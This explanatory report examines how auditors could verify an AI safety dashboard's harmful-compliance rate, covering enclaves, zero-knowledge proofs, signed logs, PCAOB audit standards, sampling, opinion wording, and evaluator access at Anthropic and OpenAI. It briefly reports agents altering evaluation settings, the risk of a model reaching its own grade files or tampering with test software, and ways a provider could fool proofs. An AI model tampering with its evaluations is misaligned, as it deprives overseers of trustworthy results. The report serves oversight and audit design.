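Running in the enclave cost roughly twice as much as running on a CPU without one. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but by their own prices that is the ratio for a CPU without an enclave, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. Most of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead of perhaps five times with GPUs that support enclaves.

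Compression is a more lasting concern. The toxicity rates of the enclave and GPU versions differ by about one answer in 500, but their accuracy on the knowledge test differs by 7.5 points, partly because of differences in other settings. The protocol can attest that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that both would comply with the same harmful requests, so a dashboard tile should state which version was tested.

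### The Gemini pilot

In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a test of a commercial model, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from an unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Google wanted to keep the model's weights secret, and the evaluators wanted to keep the prompts out of future training data, so the weights and prompts both went into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU in Google's cloud. OpenMined, a nonprofit, supplied the software that each side uses to approve the other's code before anything runs. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own private prompts.

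Trask and colleagues, citing Nvidia, put the computing overhead below 5% and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main obstacles. This overhead is far lower than the 2025 prototype's and makes attested evaluations of commercial models look practical.

The pilot shows less about whether a score can be trusted. Its report describes the setup but gives no results. Staff at AVERI, a nonprofit evaluator, graded the outputs themselves, so the enclave's guarantee appears to cover the model's answers but not the grades. They also couldn't inspect all of the code because removing Google's proprietary parts would have taken too much engineering, a limit AVERI accepted. Outsiders can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, and Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud, also runs the services that sign and verify the attestation. The authors, many of them at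 Google, acknowledge these gaps and plan to revisit them.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. It proves mathematically that a stated computation gave a stated result, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes using such proofs for benchmarks, so a developer could show that a model with secret weights reached a claimed score on public questions.

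A proof is quick to check but slow to produce, because the prover has to restate every step of the model's arithmetic in a form suited to proofs. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) measured one system and found that proving a single layer of a 7-billion-parameter model took 249 to 341 times as long as running it.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what an auditor would want. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. The auditor chooses the test text only after that, so the developer can't tune the model to it. The developer then proves the model's score on that text. For 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes under half a second.

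At 131 seconds each, 1,000 such proofs would take about 36 hours. But Liang and colleagues got these times by adding up separate benchmarks of the model's operations on synthetic data, and didn't prove a whole evaluation. Their score measures how well the model predicts a given text, such as a prepared refusal. A harmful-compliance test has to generate new answers and grade them, and a proof of the compliance rate would have to cover both steps.

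Other systems do prove generated text. According to Xia and colleagues, DeepProve handles up to 86 tokens a minute for the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3. At that rate, proving the company's 1,000 answers would take about four days if each had 500 tokens. They also list Attestable, whose vendor reports 53 tokens a second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one H100. At that speed, the same answers would take under three hours.

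Assessments from earlier in 2026 are cautious. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls such systems early-stage infrastructure. *Beyond Training* (2026) rated the method "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it studied offered these proofs. If the Attestable figure holds across other models, cost may soon no longer be the main objection. For now, an enclave is the more practical choice for a large commercial model.

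Even a perfect proof is useful only if it proves the right claim. Xia and colleagues warn that a provider could keep a large model's structure but choose weights that make it compute no more than a much smaller model would; the proof would still pass.

### Who holds the log and the key

Much current evaluation software has none of these protections. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) proposes a common format for testing AI agents built with different tools. The paper states that the current release produces unsigned files that anyone handling them could edit, and that hashes and signed attestations are only planned. One ECP command reads saved reports to calculate whether the pass rate is falling, so an edited report would affect the calculated trend.

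Adding a signature would fix only part of this problem. In ECP, the agent's side of the connection supplies the list of tools the agent used and the evidence about its decisions. A signature on that list would show that nobody changed it after it was signed, but the list could still be incomplete.

If the reporting team holds the signing key, it can change a record, rebuild the hash chain and sign the new version, and every check will pass. An independent service should therefore hold the key and receive links from the chain during the run. If it received only the final link, it would sign a log that the team had already edited. Bicakci similarly argues that someone independent should keep the list of approved hashes, because an organization that keeps its own list has a conflict of interest. It could approve a stub as easily as the real code.

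The log also needs to be protected from the model under test. A chatbot that only returns text has little opportunity to alter it, but an agent that can run commands may be able to reach the files that hold its grades. According to OpenAI, some of its agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026. Keita and Homan add the useful rule that no agent action on the agreed list may take effect until the log has recorded it. Telling the agent to keep its own log doesn't meet that rule. The recording software should run outside the agent's environment and send each entry to a machine the agent can't write to.

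This separation is still needed when the evaluation runs in an enclave. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its test software, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the system would halt. But the hashes they describe are computed as the software loads, and they warn that an administrator with a login could change the code after the enclave had issued its signed hash. A model with similar access could make the same change.

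### A signed stub is still a stub

Suppose the company adopts all of this, but its rate function is still the prototype's stub, which always returns 0.02. K-Veritas would hash this code and record its output accurately. If whoever approved the program had missed the stub, an enclave would attest that the approved program ran and returned 0.02. A zero-knowledge proof would prove that the stub returned 0.02. The same applies to a sample file, a grader that passes everything or a fallback during an outage. The signature is valid in every case because nobody changed anything after the run.

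The signature does make the stub harder to disown, because the company can't later hand over a corrected program and say it was the one that ran. The hash wouldn't match. If the auditor has the right to see the code, a few minutes' reading will expose the fixed value. The signed run records can also expose it. If they contain 60 harmful answers, the correct rate is 6.0%, and the company has signed both those answers and the 2.0% figure.

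## What counts as audit evidence, and how much is enough

By this point, an auditor checking the tile may have a signed log, a recomputed rate, the results of a seeded-record test and several explanations from staff, and must decide whether they support a signed statement about the 2.0% figure. Financial auditors face the same decision about a company's revenue or inventory, and their standards explain how to make it.

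### Figures that the company produced itself

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the US rules for auditing listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, an auditor who relies on information from the company should test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls over its accuracy and completeness. A control is a routine that prevents or catches errors, such as a second engineer's approval of each code change. The auditor should also judge whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit.

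The standard governs financial audits, not AI dashboards, but its rule applies by analogy. The 1,000 run records are accurate if the grades match the answers, and complete if every planned attempt has a record. If the records lack category labels, they may be detailed enough for a decision about the overall rate but not for one about weapons prompts.

The analogy has limits because an evaluation may leave no trace outside the company except the model provider's usage log, whereas an auditor can confirm sales directly with the company's customers and banks. If the company supplies the usage log as a file, it could easily have edited the list of calls first.

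Paragraph .10A of the standard covers electronic information that a company received from outside and gave to the auditor. It applies to fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. The auditor should find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor should then test whether the company changed the information, or test the controls over its handling. For the usage log, that could mean comparing the file with the totals on the provider's own account page.

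The PCAOB relaxed this rule before it took effect. Under its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), an auditor may skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone has altered the information enough to make it unreliable. That exception is sensible for a routine shipping document. But a company with a safety score to defend has a motive to edit its usage log, so an auditor of the tile should do the test.

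Many other countries use standards from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). In August, IAASB (2026) proposed a revision of ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. Australia's standard setter summarizes the changes in *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (AUASB, 2026). Auditors now have to consider the relevance and reliability of information, but under the revision they would have to evaluate them. The draft names five attributes of reliability (accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility), and auditors would judge which ones matter for each check. Authenticity matters a great deal for the tile because 1,000 invented run records can still add up correctly.

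The revision is still a proposal. Comments close on December 15, 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the last quarter of 2027 for the final standards. They would apply to periods beginning about 18 months after approval, or around the second quarter of 2029 if the board keeps to its schedule.

### Ranking the evidence for the tile

The PCAOB distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality, and warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. Ten screenshots of the tile are no better than one for establishing where the 2.0% came from. Evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, if the auditor obtains it directly, or if it is an original instead of a copy. These criteria suggest the following order for evidence about the tile, from weakest to strongest.

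| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A staff assurance | Someone at the company says the figure is live | Whether that person knows, and is telling the truth |
| A screenshot | The page showed 2.0% at some moment | Where the number came from, and whether anyone edited the image |
| An exported file | The company has records that could produce 2.0% | Whether the records are genuine and complete, and whether the tile uses them |
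| An observed live query | The database returned 2.0% while the auditor watched | Whether the page runs the same query, and what happens at other times |
| An independent recomputation | The records give 2.0% under the stated definition | Whether the records are genuine, and what the tile shows when a query fails |
| A seeded-record test chosen by the auditor | The display responds correctly to input that the company couldn't predict | Whether the real records are correct, and whether earlier stages work |

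The PCAOB doesn't accept answers from company staff as sufficient evidence on their own, but they are still useful. A developer who says which dashboard tiles are unfinished may save the auditor days of searching. Observation covers only one moment and may change how people behave. For example, an engineer might run the correct query while the auditor watches, even though the dashboard uses a different one.

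Details can change this order. An export the auditor runs is stronger evidence than one that arrives by email. A seeded-record test is much weaker if the company picks the day and the records, because it can then prepare the display.

The two strongest kinds of evidence, recomputation and seeded records, also can't replace each other. If a stub returns 0.02 on a day when the true rate happens to be 2.0%, recomputation will match the dashboard, and only the seeded records will expose the stub. If the company has invented its run records, the dashboard may still respond correctly to seeded ones. An auditor therefore needs both tests, along with some outside evidence that the runs took place.

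Evidence may conflict, as when the export contains 1,000 answers but the provider's log shows 50 calls. The PCAOB requires further work to resolve the inconsistency, so the auditor shouldn't choose whichever item ranks higher.

### Making one test speak for a month

The evidence so far covers one reading on one morning. The company may want a statement about all 720 hours of November, and repeating every test each hour would be impractical.

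Software helps here because ordinary code gives the same result for the same input until someone changes it. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's internal controls, allows a strategy called benchmarking, in which the auditor tests an automated control once and can rely on that test in later years if the program hasn't changed. The company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations must be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing them. For the tile, four controls would let one set of tests cover November.

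Change approval means someone other than the author approves every change to the code, settings or grader. The auditor should take the list of changes from the live server's deployment log and check that each one was approved. Starting from the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved.

Ideally, the people responsible for the score can't deploy code, write to the table of run records or turn on demonstration mode. The auditor needs the access list for the whole month, including temporary permissions, because a list from the day of the visit won't show who had access on November 12.

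The deployed code version shows whether the program the auditor tested is the one that ran. The server could log its version and a hash of its settings every hour. If all 720 entries show version 7f3a91c and the same hash, the program and settings stayed the same. But the data the program depends on can still change. PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. For the tile, the alias `assistant-latest` could start pointing to a new model without any change to the dashboard's code.

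An auditor can check the other three only if the company keeps its logs long enough. If it deletes error logs after seven days, an auditor who arrives in December can't find out whether a query failed on November 3. The auditor and the company should agree on a retention period before the month begins.

The auditor has to test these controls directly because, as the PCAOB explains, finding no errors in the figures doesn't prove that a control works. The tile could be right all month even if everyone ignored the approval rule.

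Benchmarking works best for programs that rarely change. If coding agents deploy new versions of the dashboard several times a day, a test is out of date within hours, so the company should run an automatic known-answer test with every deployment. A language-model grader is also a poor candidate for benchmarking, because it may grade the same answer differently on different days.

The auditor must eventually repeat the original test even if the program hasn't changed. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed for files of positive amounts stops working when negative amounts appear. The tile could break in the same way if a new grader returned "unsure" as well as "harmful" and "harmless".

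According to the AUASB, the IAASB's proposals would let auditors rely on controls alone in narrow circumstances, but not for what auditors call a significant risk. The PCAOB requires some direct testing of the figures, however good the controls are. The PCAOB's rule is better for a safety figure that could determine whether a company releases a model, so the auditor should also recompute some of November's readings.

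### How many items to check

A program can recompute the rate from all 1,000 records in seconds, so checking the arithmetic doesn't require a sample. Sampling is for checks that take a person's time, such as reading an answer to see whether its grade is right.

Let p be the share of items that contain an error. If the auditor picks n items at random from a large set, the chance that none contains an error is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, this chance must be no more than 5%:

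```
(1 - p)^n ≤ 0.05
n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 - p)
```

| Error rate to rule out | Random items needed, with no errors found |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, has a similar example. If an auditor can tolerate a 5% error rate and finds no errors in 60 items, the risk that the true rate is higher may be acceptably low. Two or more errors in 60 may make that risk too high. With even one error in 59 items, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7.8%, which is above the tolerable 5%.

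The size of the whole set has little effect on the sample size needed unless the set is small, so 59 records are enough for a set of a million as well as for one of 1,000. But the selection must be random and cover the whole period, because 59 records from Monday morning can't represent the week. The auditor should also sample from a list that could contain the suspected error. To look for missing attempts, for example, the auditor should start from the test plan.

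Under the PCAOB's rule for tests of controls, an auditor who can't check a selected item ordinarily counts it as an error. The same rule makes sense for a record whose answer has disappeared, because otherwise the company could improve its result by deleting the worst answers.

A 5% limit is too loose when harmful answers are rare. Suppose all 1,000 attempts have grades, with 20 harmful and 980 harmless. If 5% of the "harmless" grades are wrong, another 49 answers were harmful, and the true rate is 6.9% instead of 2.0%. The company blocks a release when the rate is above 3%, so the auditor has to rule out 11 or more wrong grades among the 980, an error rate of about 1.12%. By the formula, the auditor needs to check 266 answers graded harmless and find no wrong grades. The auditor can read all 20 answers graded harmful.

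Other evidence can reduce the sample. An appendix to PCAOB's sampling standard offers this model:

```
AR = IR × CR × AP × TD
```

AR is the risk the auditor is willing to accept of missing a serious error. IR is the risk that such an error occurs, and CR is the risk that the company's controls fail to stop it. AP is the risk that broad comparisons, such as checking the run records against the provider's log, miss the error. TD is the risk that the detailed sample misses it.

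Suppose the auditor accepts an AR of 5% and sets IR at 100%, CR at 50% and AP at 30%. Then TD can be 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%. Using 0.33 instead of 0.05 in the formula above reduces the sample needed to rule out a 5% error rate from 59 items to 22.

The inputs are judgments, and PCAOB cautions that the model leaves out some factors. Multiplying them is also valid only if the checks fail independently, but someone who can edit the run records, the usage file and the approval log could defeat several checks at once. An auditor who suspects fabrication should set CR and AP at 100% and keep the full sample.

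### Why a random sample misses the fallback

Suppose the database failed for one hour in November, and the tile showed its default of 2.0% then. The company keeps a history of what the tile displayed. The auditor picks 59 of the month's 720 hours at random and compares each displayed rate with the records.

The chance that the sample includes the bad hour is 59 / 720, or 8.2%. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would have to check 684 hours.

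The formula still holds. An auditor who finds nothing wrong will correctly conclude that fewer than 5% of the hours were false, because one false hour in 720 is only 0.14%. But the auditor still won't know whether the tile ever shows a number that nobody measured, and someone may have approved a release during the false hour.

The auditor should therefore sample code paths as well as hours. A code path is one of the routes that the program can take from the request to the display, depending on the data and settings it finds. For the tile, November might have looked like this:

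| Code path | Hours in November | Chance that 59 random hours include it |
|---|---|---|
| The query returns records | 714 | Practically 100% |
| The query returns nothing | 5 | 35% |
| The query fails and the fallback appears | 1 | 8.2% |
| Demonstration mode is on | 0 | 0% |

Demonstration mode was off throughout November, so no sample of that month's hours can include it, but someone could switch it on in December. The auditor should therefore list the paths from the code and trigger each one in a copy of the system, using the fault tests described earlier. One test is usually enough for a path that contains only ordinary code, but a path that depends on timing or on a language model needs several.

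The auditor can then use the logs to find the six unusual hours, and should check all of them. The PCAOB allows auditors to select items because they look suspicious, but the results apply only to those items. The auditor still needs to take a random sample of the other 714 hours.

### The evidence file

An auditor's conclusion is only as useful as the file that supports it. PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires enough detail for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the work to understand what the team did, what it found and why it reached its conclusion. For the tile, the file should contain:

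1. The exact claim, including the tile's label, the period and the definition of the rate.
2. A capture of the page, with the time and any filters.
3. The tile's lineage, from the network request and query to the database, code version and settings.
4. The exported run records and their hash, with a note of who exported them and how.
5. The recomputation code, its output and an explanation of any difference.
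6. The test plan, the counts of graded, failed and excluded attempts, and the provider's usage log with its source.
7. The seeded-record test, with the predictions written beforehand, the record IDs, the readings and proof of removal.
8. A list of code paths, with the expected and actual display for each.
9. The deployment log, approvals, access lists, version history and retention settings for the period.
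10. The sampling method, the selected items, the results and any items that the auditor couldn't check.
11. Evidence that contradicts the conclusion, and how the auditor dealt with it.
12. Any access that the company refused and any records that no longer exist.
13. The names of the people who did and reviewed each piece of work, with dates.

Contradictory evidence is the easiest item to leave out of an audit file. If an engineer said a dashboard tile was a placeholder and the auditor later disproved it, the file should contain both the engineer's statement and the tests that disproved it.

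Under PCAOB rules, auditors must assemble the final file within 14 days after they release a report and keep it for seven years. After those 14 days, they may add material but not delete any, and each addition needs a date, a name and a reason. An audit file for the dashboard tile would contain harmful answers and unpublished test prompts, so it needs restricted access.

### Wording the conclusion

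Financial auditors use four standard forms of conclusion, and dashboard auditors can adapt all four. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3101*, an auditor can give an unqualified opinion after completing an audit under the board's standards and concluding that the financial statements are presented fairly in all material respects. "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision.

The tile as it stands would not qualify, because its label hides the 200 failed attempts. If the company changed the tile to show the graded and failed attempts and the range, the wording could be:

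> In our opinion, the dashboard correctly displayed "2.5% (20 of 800 graded), 200 failed, possible range 2.0% to 22.0%" at 09:12 UTC on December 4, 2026, in all material respects. It computed these figures from the run records of the named model for the previous 24 hours, using the definition on the page. We express no opinion on whether the test is a good measure of safety.

This covers one reading. A statement about "every reading in November 2026" would also need the evidence on controls and code paths.

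A qualified opinion says that the figure is sound except for a stated matter. PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires the word "except" or "exception", and rejects "subject to" as too weak. If the auditor couldn't examine something, the exception must concern the possible effect on the figure, not the missing access itself. Suppose a storage fault destroyed 30 of the 800 graded answers, all of them graded harmless:

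> In our opinion, the dashboard correctly displayed the rate of 2.5% at 09:12 UTC on December 4, 2026, in all material respects, except for any correction that 30 missing answers might have required. A storage fault destroyed these answers before we could check their grades. If all 30 were harmful, the rate among graded attempts would be 6.3%.

The last sentence matters because 6.3% is above the company's 3% limit. Readers can then decide for themselves whether the gap affects their decision.

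An auditor who lacks enough evidence for either form withholds an opinion, which accountants call a disclaimer. According to PCAOB, this is ordinarily the right choice when the client itself imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. For the tile, it could read:

> We do not express an opinion on the rate of 2.5% that the dashboard displayed at 09:12 UTC on December 4, 2026. The company did not allow us to query the live database or insert test records, and we could not obtain sufficient evidence in any other way.

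This wording leaves out the checks the auditor did complete. The PCAOB forbids auditors from listing such checks when they disclaim an opinion on internal controls, because the list might overshadow the disclaimer. If the checks were listed here, a company could advertise that auditors had "recomputed" its score.

Withholding an opinion would be wrong if the auditor had found a stub behind the tile. The evidence would then be sufficient, and the auditor should give an adverse opinion, which states that the figure is false:

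> In our opinion, the dashboard did not compute the displayed rate of 2.0% from run records. The live server returned a fixed value of 0.02 whatever the records contained.

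## Who can inspect the records, and what the rules require

An auditor can discover that a server returned a fixed 0.02 only if the company lets them examine the server. Most people who rely on safety figures have no such access and can check only what the company lets them see.

### Four degrees of access

| Access | Checks that become possible | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Compare the rate with its counts, read the page's source, compare copies saved on different days | The server may send a constant |
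| The model | Rerun the test and compare the two rates | The displayed rate may not come from any run |
| Exported run records | Recompute the rate and match the records to the test plan | The records may be incomplete or invented, and the tile may not use them |
| Code and live systems | Trace the query, add seeded records, cut off the database | Someone may have fabricated the records |

Outsiders can sometimes check for defaults using only public material. Cao and colleagues could match nine of FLARE's published scores to a default because FLARE's scoring code is public. Outsiders can't do this if a dashboard's code is private.

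Someone with access to the model can rerun the test. If they grade 1,000 answers and find 60 harmful, chance can't explain the gap between 6.0% and the tile's 2.0%, though a different model version, safety filter or grader might. If they find 30, chance could plausibly explain the gap, because two real runs with a true rate of 2% differ by a percentage point or more over a tenth of the time. A rerun can therefore expose a constant far from the true rate, but not one close to it.

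With exported records, an auditor can recompute a score exactly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a case in which outsiders received such records. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become if someone retrained them to cause harm. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat these tests, so OpenAI shared its evaluation rollouts, the transcripts of test runs, with assessors over several weeks. The assessors recommended changes to the method, and OpenAI adopted some of them. Their job was to review the method, but an auditor could recompute a score from the same kind of file.

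An auditor needs access to the code and live systems to find a placeholder value that happens to match the true rate, or a fallback value that appears during an outage.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of leading AI companies. Higher levels give auditors more access and readers more reason to trust the conclusion. The last column of the table below applies the paper's descriptions to a hardcoded metric.

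| Level | Typical access | Duration | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 | Chance of finding a hardcoded metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model through an API, and a little internal information | A few weeks to a few months | Achievable now | Low, unless the figure is badly wrong |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some system internals, samples of testing logs, internal documents, staff interviews | Months at least | Early to mid-2026 | Fair, if the auditor samples that metric |
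| AAL-3, high | Full model access, detailed logs, authority to examine any system | Several years | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | High |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs throughout, several audit teams, short-notice inspections | Continuous | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | High, even if the company fabricates records |

At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without verifying it. At AAL-2, they reproduce a sample of its internal evaluations to check that it ran them as described. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch sloppy practices and cherry-picked results, so AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor would have a reasonable chance of finding the stub.

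It could still go unnoticed, because AAL-2 auditors see only samples of the logs and assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. In a sample of 100 of the company's 1,000 records, an auditor would expect two harmful answers if the tile's figure were right and six if the true rate were 6.0%. Finding three or four wouldn't be surprising in either case. An AAL-3 auditor could find out whether the figure is right by reading the tile's code and testing it.

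Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. But these audits judge the safety of a company's systems and practices, which is a far larger job than checking one page. The tests on the tile need access to one database, one set of code and a copy of the system, probably for days or weeks. A company could open its dashboard to AAL-3-style inspection long before it was ready to open everything else.

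### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

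Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

The redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

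Similar terms could work for a dashboard audit. The public could learn that a tile was hardcoded without seeing any of the company's code. But readers couldn't check the reasoning, so they would have to trust the auditor.

Access this broad should include run records. Whether it extends to the code behind any particular dashboard is unclear.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The program OpenAI announced on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* details one assessor's terms.

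| Assessor | Subject | Test and monitoring records it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Evaluation results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | None named in the quoted description |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of training and evaluation rollouts, and monitoring records |
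| Transluce | The scope and quality of internal alignment evaluations | Selected evaluations and many transcripts of past runs |

The program therefore covers some run records. OpenAI also lists source code among the resources it shares, but each assessor gets only what its evaluation needs, and none of the four is assigned to check a dashboard. Transluce comes closest, because it could recompute some scores from the transcripts. However, its published terms don't mention dashboard code, and Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

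OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information and delays in publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings become public. That is sensible when a finding would help attackers. If the finding is a stub, however, the company could replace the code during the delay, and readers of the report would then find a working tile. The report should therefore state how long the tile displayed the false figure.

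The assessors have more freedom than before. Under the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025, they needed its written approval to publish anything. Apollo Research now reports that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Both Apollo Research and Transluce are allowed to explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its full findings.

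Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned during a dashboard audit that a tile was a placeholder, Apollo Research would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own proof, such as a failed seeded-record test, before publishing that. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo Research could report the refusal.

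Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that nobody can read the company's internal Slack messages. Such messages could show who knew that a figure was false. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

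According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo Research has said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which may leave its main questions unanswered.

### The White House accord

Both companies connect their programs to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they and others signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

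Such a pledge doesn't by itself settle who qualifies as an auditor, who pays them or what they may inspect. Months before the accord, Brundage and colleagues argued that audits of AI companies need rules on these points. They want accreditation, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. They also want a nonprofit body, modeled on the PCAOB, that can hold auditors accountable. Without such rules, a company could shop around for a lenient auditor.

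Many of the paper's authors have an interest in this because they work for organizations that assess AI systems or could gain business from audits, including AVERI, Apollo Research, Transluce, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Their argument is still good. The United States created the PCAOB in 2002 because financial auditors, who had largely regulated themselves, had failed to stop the frauds at Enron and WorldCom.

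### Logging under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its main rule on logs covers the operation of AI systems rather than evaluation dashboards. Article 12 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, the Act lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

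These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices.

An Article 12 log might show that a hiring system rejected an applicant at 14:03. A run record would show what the system did with a test application, along with a grade. The log of a deployed system usually contains no grades, so someone would have to grade the outputs before calculating a harmful-compliance rate from it. A company could keep perfect Article 12 logs and still display a hardcoded test result.

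Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to include test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years. National authorities can inspect it, and Article 74 lets them demand the system's source code if they need it and other checks have proved insufficient. For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 92 lets the European Commission run its own evaluations and request access to the model, including its source code. Only regulators have these powers, so a customer who doubts a dashboard tile can't use them. It is also uncertain whether "source code" would include a separate dashboard program.

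Article 12 doesn't specify a log format. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been developing a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which describes common logging capabilities and a shared way to structure the information. A draft went to national standards bodies for a vote in 2025. Following the standard is voluntary. Companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with Article 12 only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. A common format would make logs easier to compare, but it wouldn't show that a dashboard reads them.

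### False statements under state law

Two American states have laws that could apply when a company publishes a false safety figure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not misrepresent whether they follow their published safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers above that threshold.

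Whether a hardcoded 2.0% would break SB 53 depends on what the tile measures. The law defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to certain kinds of incident in which a single event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A false rate for biological weapons prompts could break the law, but one for everyday fraud prompts probably wouldn't, unless the company also used it to claim that it was following its framework.

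The reason for the error matters too, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company with sound checks might qualify for this exemption if those checks missed a forgotten stub. It would have a much weaker case if an engineer had warned managers that the figure was a placeholder.

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't require an outside audit. A developer that redacts a document the law requires it to publish must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

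New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced that the attorney general would be able to sue large developers for false statements or missing reports. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more useful to an auditor because it required developers to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat the procedure. Hochul and the legislature then agreed to rewrite the act along the lines of California's law, which has no such requirement.
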